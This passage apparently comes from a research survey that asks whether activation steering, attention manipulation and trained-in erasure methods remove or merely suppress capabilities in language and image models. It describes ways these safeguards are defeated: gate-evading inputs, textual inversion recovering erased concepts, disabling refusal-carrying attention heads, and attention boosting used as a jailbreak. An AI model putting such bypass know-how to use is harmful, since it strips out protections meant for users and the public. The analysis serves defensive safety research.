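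When the loss of ability was limited to one percentage point, 32 of the 56 cases had no usable steering strength. Of the other 24, 9 (37.5%) still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the retest. Steering still changed the behaviour in 23 of the 24, so the failures came almost entirely from lost ability. Some of these failures may be due to statistical uncertainty, because a case passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the limit, which is hard with about 1,500 questions per test. The share that passed rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five.

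Steering also reduced performance outside the three protected tests. At the settings chosen for the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points. This average is based on 64 questions per model, and the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%, and by more when steering was stronger.

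Refusal was difficult to increase in free-form replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average refusal score was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with steering toward refusal. Steering away from refusal lowered it to 2.25. This seems to conflict with the yoga example, but Arditi and colleagues used harmless requests, which the models almost always answered, so refusal had far more room to rise. Operators care most about borderline and harmful requests, where there may be less room for an increase.

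*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for the loss of ability. During training, activations come to occupy a particular region, and the later layers learn to handle activations from that region. A small steering shift keeps an activation inside the region, but a large one moves it outside, where the later layers can't process it properly. This explanation fits the clamp that needed a value near −20 to have its full effect, and Bas and Novak's finding that as they increased the steering strength, traits grew stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout.

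Besides lowering test scores, steering can affect behaviours it wasn't meant to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures these effects separately from the intended one and tries to predict them before the vector is used. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only a short stretch at the start kept most of the control over harmful requests and reduced general ability less than steering for longer. In one example, an edit to the last token of the prompt made the model begin with "Sorry", and it completed the refusal without further steering. The text the model has already written seems to keep the refusal going.

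### Drifting back during a reply

A model's own text can also counteract steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models ordinary "explain how" questions while steering them toward an unrelated topic by adding a vector at every token of the reply. In 3.8% of its replies, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!", started again and gave a better answer, although the steering was still on. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart.

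The model doesn't need to detect the edit to restart, since reading the off-topic text is enough. When McKenzie and colleagues had unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue the off-topic beginnings of those replies, it corrected course more often than the steered model did, and about 95% of its attempts succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Staying on topic afterward is harder to explain, because a matching stretch of ordinary on-topic text accounted for only about half of the improvement.

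The more worrying result for safety is that adding one sentence to the prompt, which any user could do, raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The sentence told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. McKenzie and colleagues left safety-related steering for future work, so it is unknown whether such a sentence would help against steering toward refusal. They also counted only explicit restarts, so the figures leave out cases where the model returned to the topic without explicitly restarting.

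Other steering shows no sign of wearing off. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models away from expressing doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer. This removed 99% to 100% of the detectable doubt at every point up to the fiftieth paragraph. The difference may be that an explanation of probability that drifts into body positions plainly doesn't answer the question, whereas an answer without expressions of doubt still does. If so, steering a model to refuse might also last, since a refusal is a normal reply to many requests.

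### Steering only when the topic comes up

Defenders of steering can reply that most of this damage comes from applying the vector to everything. Conditional steering applies it only to inputs that call for it:

h̃ = h + g(h)·αv

Here g(h) is a gate, close to 1 when the activations suggest a blocked topic and close to 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, conditional activation steering (CAST), which Bas and Novak describe as context-dependent control. Clamping is also conditional, since it acts only where a feature is active. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends clamping on that basis.

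MLLMEraser, the method of Ding and colleagues, applies the idea to models that take both pictures and text. Its "erasure direction" is really a refusal direction. It comes from contrasting harmful requests that the model refuses with ones that it answers, and Ding and colleagues accordingly speak of erasure "at the response level". The gate is a matrix calculation:

h̃ = h + λWPh

The matrix P removes every component found in the activations for material the model should keep. W then maps what remains of the activations for blocked material onto the refusal direction, and λ sets the strength. For material the model should keep, Ph is close to zero, so the activation h hardly changes.

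Ding and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about real celebrities and invented people, some of whom the model was supposed to forget. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Questions about | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| People to forget | 42.40 → 11.20 | 67.20 → 19.20 |
| The same people, with reworded questions and altered pictures | 40.00 → 25.20 | 68.80 → 38.40 |
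| People to keep | 45.23 → 43.54 | 66.20 → 65.86 |
| Real celebrities | 47.00 → 45.43 | 78.33 → 78.32 |

The gate protects other knowledge very well. Without it, Qwen's accuracy fell to 13.29% for people whose information it should retain and 4.05% for the celebrities. Steering can therefore be selective, at least when the operator has examples of what to block and what to keep.

The loss of accuracy under steering doesn't show that anything has been removed from the model. Ding and colleagues present the method as reversible, and *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) objects to run-time methods for that reason. For a hosted service, the weak point is the gate. Rewording the questions and altering the pictures reduced the loss of accuracy from 48.0 points to 30.4 in Qwen, and from 31.2 to 14.8 in LLaVA. These were routine variations, not attempts to defeat the method. An attacker would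 look for a question about a blocked person that produces activations made up only of components that P deletes. Under the formula, WPh would then be zero and the model would run as if unsteered.

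## Does attention manipulation remove a capability?

Editing a model's attention while it runs leaves its weights unchanged, so this control can only suppress a capability. Developers can also train a change in attention into the weights, as Forget-Me-Not does for image models, but those results are harder to interpret.

### Cutting off one word

Image and language models both compute attention as

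softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key. In an image model, as Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) set out in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Q = fW_Q, K = cW_K and V = cW_V. Here f stands for the features of the half-finished picture, c for the text vectors, and the three W matrices are trained weights.

Suppose the prompt is "blood on snow" and d is 4. For one patch of the picture, the dot products of its query with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives the scores in the table, and the softmax turns them into weights. The value vectors here have two coordinates instead of the hundreds in a real model. The first pushes the patch toward red liquid and the second toward white ground.

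| Word | Score | Value | Weight | Weight after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 2 | (10, 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| on | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| snow | 1 | (0, 10) | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Patch receives | | | (6.7, 2.4) | (0, 7.3) |

The patch initially comes out mostly as blood. When the operator sets the attention weight on "blood" to zero and rescales the other two weights to sum to one, the patch comes out as snow.

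The cut blocks the route from "blood" to the patch, but W_V still turns "blood" into (10, 0), and the later layers would still draw blood if they received (6.7, 2.4). Another word can give the patch nearly the same input. If the prompt ended in "wound" instead of "snow", with the same score and a value of (9, 1), the patch would receive (6.6, 0.7) even with "blood" cut off. The text encoder also lets later words pick up information from earlier ones, so in a real model the vector for "snow" might contain some of the information from "blood".

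Xie and colleagues note that erasure methods generally assume a model keeps its concepts at least partly separate. This kind of attention manipulation also requires the prompt to express the concept in words that the operator can identify.

### Reweighting while an image model runs

*Attention Shift* (Garg and Tiwari, 2024) amplifies a safe word instead of cutting an unsafe one. A language model first checks the prompt and rewrites it if necessary. For example, "A child carrying a machine gun" becomes "A child carrying a machine toy". The method then increases the weight on "toy" tenfold in the cross-attention maps so that the substitute dominates the picture.

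Garg and Tiwari measured how well the pictures still matched the original unsafe prompt using CLIP, a model that scores the fit between images and text. For nudity, the score fell from 29.6 to 26.0 for direct requests and from 30.3 to 27.0 for indirect ones. For children with guns, it fell less, from 33.6 to 32.1 for direct requests and from 31.7 to 30.8 for indirect ones. Each figure is an average over 100 pictures and covers both steps together, so the rewriting may account for most of the improvement. If the language model misses an unsafe prompt, the method has no safe word to promote. Garg and Tiwari also warn that someone could easily reverse the procedure to generate harmful pictures, which is possible only because the image model can still draw them.

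SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024), one of the run-time safeguards that *Decoupled Safety Control* builds on, includes a step called "re-attention", but this step doesn't edit attention weights. SAFREE starts with the text. It leaves out each word of the prompt in turn and measures how far the rest lies from a subspace spanned by unsafe phrases. If leaving out a word increases that distance noticeably, the word was pulling the prompt toward the unsafe subspace, and SAFREE projects that word's vector away from the subspace.

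Re-attention comes afterwards and works on the picture's internal features. The program computes these features under both the original and the filtered prompt, then splits them into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform. The coarse patterns carry overall layout, style and colour. Wherever a coarse component F is larger under the filtered prompt than under the original, the program shrinks it:

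F′ = s·F(filtered), with s < 1

Text filtering accounts for most of the reduction in nudity. On the adversarial prompts in P4D, the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity 98.7% of the time. Filtering the text, with a rule that adjusts how many denoising steps use the filtered prompt, reduced this to 46.1%, and adding re-attention reduced it to 38.4%. On MMA-Diffusion, filtering reduced the rate from 95.7% to 59.8%, and re-attention reduced it only slightly more, to 58.5%. So more than a third of the P4D attacks and more than half of the MMA-Diffusion attacks still produced nudity in ways that the filter didn't block.

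### Forget-Me-Not

Forget-Me-Not closes the route from word to picture by fine-tuning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, used a few pictures of the unwanted concept. At each training step, the program adds noise to one of them, runs the network with a prompt that names the concept, and collects the attention maps for the concept's words. The loss is the sum of the squares of every entry in those maps:

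L = Σ ‖a^[n]‖²

Here a is the attention map from one layer, [n] selects the part for the concept's words, and the sum is over all the cross-attention layers. Training changes the weights to reduce L. It can take as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds.

In the earlier example, the weight on "blood" is 0.665 to three decimal places, which adds 0.665² = 0.44 to the loss. If training lowers the score for "blood" from 2 to −3, the weight falls to 0.013 and its share of the loss to less than 0.0002. Changes to W_Q and W_K are enough to do this. W_V determines what "blood" contributes once attention reaches it, but it doesn't enter into that layer's attention map, and it affects the loss only through the queries of later layers. The loss therefore puts little direct pressure on whatever draws the blood. (Other methods rewrite W_K and W_V by formula.)

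This fits the aim of Zhang and colleagues, who define forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", or separating the words from the pictures. In one of their examples, the prompt "James Bond" originally produced Daniel Craig almost every time. After they weakened the link between the prompt and Craig, other Bond actors appeared.

Their measure of forgetting also concerns the link between a concept's name and its pictures. Before and after training, they used textual inversion to find the vector that best reproduces pictures of the concept, then compared it with the vector for the concept's name. The similarity fell from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh and from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk. This drop indicates that the link has weakened, but the model may still be able to draw the pictures.

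Some evidence suggests that indirect requests can still elicit a concept after attention manipulation. In Garg and Tiwari's comparison, Forget-Me-Not lowered the CLIP score for direct requests for nudity from 29.6 to 28.1, but left the score for indirect requests at 30.3.

Zhang and colleagues dismissed a simpler method, deleting the concept's word from the vocabulary, because textual inversion could still recover the concept. Pham and colleagues later applied that test to Forget-Me-Not itself. The average share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object rose from 3.9% to 44.6%, but this hides a sharp split between objects:

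| Object | Original model | After Forget-Me-Not | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 96.2% | 2.0% | 93.4% |
| Gas pump | 76.6% | 7.8% | 80.4% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 22.6% | 74.4% |
| Garbage truck | 83.2% | 6.4% | 69.6% |
| Tench (a fish) | 79.6% | 0.4% | 60.6% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Church | 79.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
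| English springer (a dog) | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the first six objects combined, the recovered fraction is 81%. By the standard Zhang and colleagues applied to deleting words, the method didn't remove these objects from the model.

The last three cases could reflect removal, a failed search, or a damaged model. Textual inversion can capture these objects, since it brought back chain saws and churches after ESD (64.0% and 87.4%) and springers after UCE (69.6%). But the search could still have failed in the Forget-Me-Not models, where a usable vector may be harder to find.

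Damage seems the most likely explanation, because the few models that resisted Pham and colleagues' attacks also drew poorly when given unrelated prompts. The loss has no term that protects the rest of the model, and Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network tended to break its ability to make images. In some cases the model collapsed before it had forgotten the concept. They also acknowledge that the settings may need adjusting by hand for each concept, so the same settings could easily leave one object recoverable and ruin the model when applied to another. A ruined model may meet the definition of removal for churches, but only because it has lost much else too.

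A fairer test would check whether the church model still draws other buildings well, and whether it relearns churches faster than a model that was never trained on them.

### Drawing a language model's attention to its instructions

In language models, attention manipulation is mostly used to strengthen an instruction that the model might otherwise not follow. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, a method that changes selected attention heads, which are the attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel. In those heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on everything outside a highlighted passage by a small number α, usually 0.01, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.

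PASTA requires a search for the right attention heads, which takes about two hours according to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), the paper on a recent successor. Two other successors act on every head and need no search. SpotLight (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025, *Spotlight Your Instructions*) intervenes only if the instruction's share of attention is below a target ψ. It multiplies the instruction's weights by ψ divided by the current share, then rescales so that all weights sum to 1. InstABoost (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*) adds a constant B to the instruction's scores before the softmax, which multiplies its weights by e^B before rescaling.

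The formulas give quite different results for the same starting point. This table shows the share of attention an instruction ends up with in one affected head:

| Share before | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, ψ = 10% | InstABoost, e^B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 98% | 30% | 81% |

Attention manipulation can have a strong effect when a prompt contains conflicting facts. In one test, each prompt gave LLaMA-7B an old fact and a new one that replaced it, for instance that an athlete used to play basketball but now plays baseball. The model rated the new fact as more likely than the old one in 58.5% of cases without PASTA, and in 98.8% when PASTA highlighted the new fact using attention heads chosen on other tasks. The model's weights were unchanged, and the old fact was still in the prompt.

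To test SpotLight on safety, Venkateswaran and Contractor gave seven models a system prompt that listed harmful topics and told them to answer "I cannot answer" to any request about those topics. On 2,000 harmful requests, SpotLight increased refusals by an average of 6.2%, and refusals in the exact words by 9.7%. Over five-turn conversations, compliance with formatting and wording instructions dropped by 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it. This supports the idea that system prompts lose influence partly because attention to them fades.

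Too much attention to the instruction can make a model neglect the question. PASTA made two of the seven models refuse every harmless request. Guardieiro and colleagues told a model to sound sad and asked it how it defined art. With SpotLight's target set to 40%, the model described its sadness without discussing art. Their own method avoided this problem, but it didn't help with every kind of instruction. On toxicity, it scored 62%, compared with 64% for the plain instruction, a difference well within the margin of error.

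Boosting also makes an instruction harder to override without making it impossible. Guardieiro and colleagues model the instruction and the rest of the text as competing sets of rules. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step, boosting multiplies the force that the competing text needs by

(m·e^B + k)/(m + k)

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and e^B = 10, the competing text has to be 1.9 times as strong.

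The same technique can make a model less safe. Guardieiro and colleagues tested it as a jailbreak, which requires control over the running model, by boosting attention to an instruction to comply with harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct never complied when given the instruction without the boost, but complied 59.4% of the time with InstABoost. The boost adds no knowledge about the subject of a request, so whatever the model knew about it was already in the weights.

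One could object that instructions do change the weights, in a sense. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, show that an instruction's effect on the MLP in a given layer is equivalent to a weight update. Let A be the activations entering the MLP without the instruction, and A + δ the activations with it. If W is the MLP's first weight matrix, then adding

ΔW = WδAᵀ/‖A‖²

gives (W + ΔW)A = W(A + δ), so the altered layer treats A exactly as the original layer would treat A + δ. But this update is different for every token, and it vanishes with the instruction. When Dherin and colleagues deleted a one-sentence safety instruction from Gemma 3 1B's prompt, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 13.8% to 26.5%.

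### The heads that carry refusal

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that a model's refusals depend on by disabling heads one at a time. They shrank each head's query or key matrix almost to zero, which makes its attention scores nearly equal, so the head averages information from all the tokens it can attend to. The test requires access to the weights but changes only about 0.006% of them.

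For each harmful request, researchers evenly spread the attention of the head that most affected the model's response. Llama-2-7b-chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, a chat model built from the same base, it rose from 27% to 55%. Disabling Llama-2's safety heads hardly lowered its scores on five general tests. Spreading attention evenly can't add knowledge about the subject of a request, so these heads carry refusal, not the knowledge needed to answer. Disabling them resembles deleting the refusal direction, which also allows the model to give answers it was already capable of giving.

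The heads seem to supply information that other parts of the model use when refusing. When Zhou and colleagues replaced all of the safety-trained model's attention weights with those from before safety training, the model remained almost as safe. This suggests that the heads could already pick out the relevant cues and that safety training mostly changed how the model uses them.

The effect of disabling a head depends heavily on how the tester disables it. When Zhou and colleagues flattened the attention of heads chosen for a whole set of requests, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 63 to 68 percentage points, compared with at most 2 points when they shrank the heads' output. This difference may help explain why Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that zeroing the output of up to 20 heads reversed at most one of 39 to 50 refusals in each of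 three models. Their choice of heads may also have contributed, because they selected heads by how much attention went to the system prompt, not by their effect on refusal.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that silencing the outputs of attention heads had a large effect. They ranked heads by how far each one's output pointed along the refusal direction, then silenced the highest-ranked ones while four chat models answered 50 harmful requests. Silencing a moderate number substantially increased harmful answers. With about 200 silenced, the models' replies became very short or incoherent. The share of the Qwen model's replies saying it wasn't sure what the user meant rose from 4% with 100 heads silenced to 46% with 200. A harmfulness score could count such replies as safe, although they probably reflect confusion.

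Huang and colleagues then tried to make refusal less dependent on a few heads. Their training method switches off random heads at each step, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on any particular one. Afterwards, silencing the top-ranked heads weakened refusal less, and the models resisted several published jailbreaks better while remaining about as useful. The suppression is harder to bypass because a tester has to disable more of the model, but the training does not target the knowledge the model refuses to share.

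## Does training the control into the weights turn suppression into removal?

Present evidence suggests that training a control into the weights usually suppresses a capability rather than removing it. Several of the best-known methods for erasing a concept or a body of knowledge take a run-time control and train the model to behave as if it were always on. This blocks the easiest way to bypass the control, but most of the models that researchers have tested closely seem to have kept most of what the training was meant to erase.

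### Negative guidance as a training target

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes an image model to do by itself what negative guidance does from outside. During training, a frozen copy of the original model makes two noise predictions for a half-finished picture x at step t. One has no prompt, ε(x,t), and the other has the unwanted concept c as its prompt, ε(x,c,t). The program then adjusts the new model so that its own prediction for c moves toward

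ε(x,t) − η[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

The bracketed term is the direction toward the concept, and η sets how far to move in the opposite direction. To erase nudity, Gandikota (2023) set η to 1 and used "nudity" as the prompt.

This target is a special case of negative prompting. When the user's prompt is empty, the standard rule becomes

ε_np + s(ε_∅ − ε_np) = ε_∅ − (s − 1)(ε_np − ε_∅)

which is the ESD target with η = s − 1. So when someone prompts a perfectly trained ESD model with "nudity", it predicts what the original would have produced from an empty prompt, with "nudity" as the negative prompt and a guidance scale of 2. The sampler then applies its usual guidance on top.

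In terms of probability, the target describes images in proportion to

p(x) / p(c | x)^η

where p(x) is the original model's unprompted distribution and p(c | x) measures how well a picture fits the concept. Take two pictures that are equally common without a prompt, one with p(c | x) = 0.8 and the other with 0.01. Given the prompt c, the original model favours the first by 80 to 1. With η = 1, the ESD target favours the second by 80 to 1.

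The formula doesn't lower p(x). A model could meet the target exactly and still draw the concept as often as before when the prompt is empty. The training also covers only the prompt c and any text the network treats the same way, whereas run-time guidance pushes the image away from the concept whatever the user types. One version of ESD, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, and the other, ESD-u, trains the rest of the denoising network.

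ESD is trained into the model's weights, so nobody can switch it off by editing the sampler. In the ESD paper's abstract, Gandikota and three co-authors wrote that the method removes concepts permanently, so it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". But Pham and colleagues later used learned vectors to bring back most of the erased objects without changing the weights.

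Later methods still build on guidance. *Set You Straight* (2025) fine-tunes a model by reversing the direction of classifier-free guidance only in the middle and late denoising steps, so the early steps can still lay out a normal picture.

### Rewriting what a word contributes

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) changes the weights by formula instead of by training. In the "blood on snow" example, the matrix W_V turned the word "blood" into a push toward red liquid. UCE rewrites W_V, and the matrix W_K that produces the keys, so that "blood" yields roughly what a harmless replacement would. For a concept with text vector c, a replacement c*, and vectors c_j for concepts to keep, it finds the matrix W that minimises

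‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + Σ_j ‖Wc_j − W₀c_j‖²

where W₀ is the old matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = W₀ + r·cᵀM⁻¹, with r = W₀(c* − c) and M = ccᵀ + Σ_j c_jc_jᵀ

Assuming M has an inverse, the edit adds the fixed vector r multiplied by the number cᵀM⁻¹z for any text vector z. When that number is zero, z produces the same keys and values as before. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 coordinates, so an edit aimed at one vector leaves a 767-dimensional space of inputs unaffected. Real edits cover several vectors for each concept, but the unaffected space is still very large.

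Although the algebra doesn't prove that some vector in that space will produce the concept, it does show that UCE changes the response to certain inputs and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including the layers that generate the image. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) calls this kind of outcome "conditional suppression", in contrast to eliminating the model's capacity to generate the concept.

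### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

A prompted image model draws a picture x with probability proportional to p(x)·p(c | x), where c is the prompt, so an erasure method can work on either factor. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, calls the two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Avoidance interferes with how the prompt guides the picture and may leave p(x) alone. Destruction keeps the guidance and makes pictures of the concept improbable even without a prompt. The final version of their larger study (NeurIPS 2025) defines destruction as reducing the unconditional likelihood of the concept, "potentially removing it entirely", so a concept can meet the definition and still be in the weights.

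They tested seven methods on ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three artistic styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol), using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, the seven were:

- RECE, which repeats a UCE-like edit, each time finding a text vector that still revives the concept and erasing that too.
- STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against the ones it finds.
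- Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on pictures of the concept.
- Task vectors, which first fine-tune the model to draw the concept better and then move the original weights the opposite way, θ′ = θ − 1.75(θ_tuned − θ).

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object. The unedited model scores about 78%. The learned vector comes from textual inversion, and the adversarial prompts come from the UnlearnDiffAtk search, run separately on each erased model. In the "finishing" test, the unedited model runs the first ten of fifty steps and the erased model runs the rest.

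| Method | Concept named in prompt | Learned vector | Adversarial prompt | Finishing the original's picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
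| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Taking 78% as the original score, the learned vector's recovered fraction is 91% for UCE, 84% for ESD-x, 73% for RECE, 40% for ESD-u, 8% for STEREO, 5% for the task vector and zero for gradient ascent. Textual inversion can supply part of a concept by itself, but this was equally possible in every model. The gap between 71.2% and 0.6% must therefore come from the models, either because UCE's weights hold more of the concept or because the search works better in them.

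The added-noise column is stronger evidence that the concept remains, because that test uses the original prompt and involves no training on pictures of the concept. It still raised ESD-u's figure from 1.0% to 27.7%. Keeping the best of many attempts inflates that figure, but under the same procedure gradient ascent reached only 2.7% and STEREO 1.1%. Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and both versions of ESD still encode the concept and only weakly guide generation away from it.

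The images that replaced the concept fit this reading. As the erasure grew stronger, the ESD models changed abruptly and produced varied replacements. The formula roughly predicts this, because a model that avoids the concept can still draw from the whole unprompted distribution. Under gradient ascent and task vectors, the concept degraded gradually, and the images tended to settle on one neighbouring concept.

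The final version of the study adds a test in which the researchers train a small classifier to judge whether a half-finished picture contains the concept, then nudge the picture at each step in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. According to a Paper Notes summary of the paper, Lu and colleagues recovered the object in 45.6% of pictures for UCE, 30.2% for the task vector, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Adding noise as well raised these rates to 75.6%, 35.1%, 20.3% and 4.1%. The classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it could be supplying some of the recovered object. But it rarely brought the object back after gradient ascent, which suggests that the erased UCE model contributed a good deal to its own results.

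Two other studies searched for starting noise instead of text. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* covered nine erasure methods and six concepts, and found several distinct starting points from which an erased model reproduced the same forbidden picture. This is limited evidence that the model retained the concept, because starting noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture and could encode the picture itself. Checking that the noise is statistically plausible only partly rules this out. Weng (2026), in *M ErasureBench*, found that when the search used the erased model's own weights, a prompt naming the concept still produced it, with visible disruption, but the erasure often held when the tester had to search on a substitute model.

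### The price of destruction

A defender of trained-in controls could accept all this about UCE and ESD but argue that gradient ascent does remove the object, because no search or nudge brought it back in more than 6.5% of pictures.

Gradient ascent suppressed the erased concept more than general damage can explain. Recognition of unrelated concepts fell by a third, from about 78% to 52.2%, while recognition of the erased concept stayed near zero even under attack. Whether this meets the definition of removal is still open, because none of these tests changes the weights.

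Two of the other methods would have counted as successes if testing had stopped at prompts, but other tests brought back the erased content. Task-vector models resisted the learned vector almost as well as gradient-ascent models did. Yet a model of the same kind, given a partly masked copy of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, filled the gap recognisably, and classifier guidance revived erased objects about five times as often as the learned vector had. STEREO, as noted earlier, resisted the input searches but produced the erased content when it finished pictures that the original model had begun. The half-finished pictures can't fully explain that result, because the gradient-ascent models were given the same kind of pictures and reached only 3.2%.

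Every method that resisted recovery also did worse on unrelated concepts. The four methods that kept recognition of unrelated concepts above 70% still produced the erased concept in at least 31.8% of pictures under the learned vector. The three that held recovery to 6.3% or less scored between 52.2% and 60.4% on unrelated concepts. The gradient-ascent runs were already kept short, at 60 training steps, or 10 for two of the objects, because longer runs ruin the model.

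Results from seven methods on one old image model don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues also report that existing fine-tuning methods visibly degrade unrelated pictures, but they attribute this to using the same strategy for very different concepts, which a better method could avoid. MACE and AdvUnlearn blocked nearly all the published nudity prompts with little loss of image quality, though those prompts were fixed in advance. Still, removing a concept may require some collateral loss, since a model that completely lost Van Gogh's style might not be able to produce a convincing Edvard Munch.

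### Negative guidance on top of an erased model

An operator who doubts that an erasure is complete might also run negative guidance, expecting the combination to be safer. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using DUO, a method that fine-tunes an image model on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. Higher values of DUO's β setting keep the model closer to the original. They added Safe Latent Diffusion at its Medium setting, first with an ordinary list of negative words and then with a learned vector instead. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced a safe picture.

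| Test | β | DUO alone | With negative words | With a learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| Nudity | 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 |
| Nudity | 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 99.0 |
| Nudity | 2,000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 93.7 |
| Violence | 250 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Violence | 500 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Violence | 1,000 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Violence | 2,000 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

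For nudity, the negative words added almost nothing, and SAFREE, the other safeguard in the study, lowered the safe share from 92.6% to 84.2% at β = 500, a drop of about eight of the 95 prompts. But the title's claim is too strong for violence, where the words tripled the safe share at β = 2,000, although they also changed ordinary features of the pictures more.

Shin and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that guidance subtracts the network's prediction for the unwanted concept, and an erased model no longer produces that prediction when given the concept's name. The ESD formula suggests that combining erasure with negative prompting could even push the picture toward the concept. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the unprompted prediction was 0, the concept's was 4, and an attacker's prompt gave 4.1. Perfect ESD training with η = 1 would move the prediction for the concept's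 name to −4. If the attacker's prompt still gave 4.1, standard negative prompting with that name would produce −4 + 7.5 × 8.1 = 56.75, compared with 30.75 without a negative prompt. DUO trains toward a different target, so this doesn't explain Shin and colleagues' numbers, but it is a reason to test any such combination before relying on it.

The learned vector restores the guidance because it evokes the concept through an input that the erasure did not block. Shin and colleagues found the vector by running textual inversion on the erased model, with a set of harmful pictures as examples. A vector found in one DUO model worked in the others, and it also produced a harmful picture when the researchers used it as a prompt in the original Stable Diffusion. The erased models evidently share part of their representation of nudity with the original. The better safety scores in the last column are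 therefore also evidence of suppression, since guidance away from a concept can work only if the network can still predict it. However, at β = 1,000, pictures in the nudity test were less similar to the original model's with the vector (0.63) than with negative words (0.74), on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Steering trained into a language model

Language models have counterparts to both kinds of image method. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) resembles ESD. It uses a language model's ability to estimate how likely a passage is to belong to a concept, and trains the model to give less probability to text that the model itself would classify as belonging to it. The training target has the same general form as p(x)/p(c | x)^η, and, like ESD, the method starts from what the model has already learned about the concept.

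RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is closer to activation steering. It picks one random direction u and one layer of the network. On hazardous text x_f, training moves that layer's activations toward a long vector along u. On ordinary text x_r, training holds them where they were:

L = ‖h(x_f) − k·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model, k sets the length of the vector, and α sets how strongly training protects ordinary text. After training, later layers receive a large, meaningless signal whenever the text is hazardous, and the model tends to write gibberish.

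Both terms of this loss depend only on activations at the chosen layer, so it produces no gradient for the weights after that layer. A version of the frozen-weights argument therefore applies to the later layers. If something restores the original activation at the chosen layer, they will run exactly as they did before the unlearning. Any knowledge that RMU removes must come from the earlier layers.

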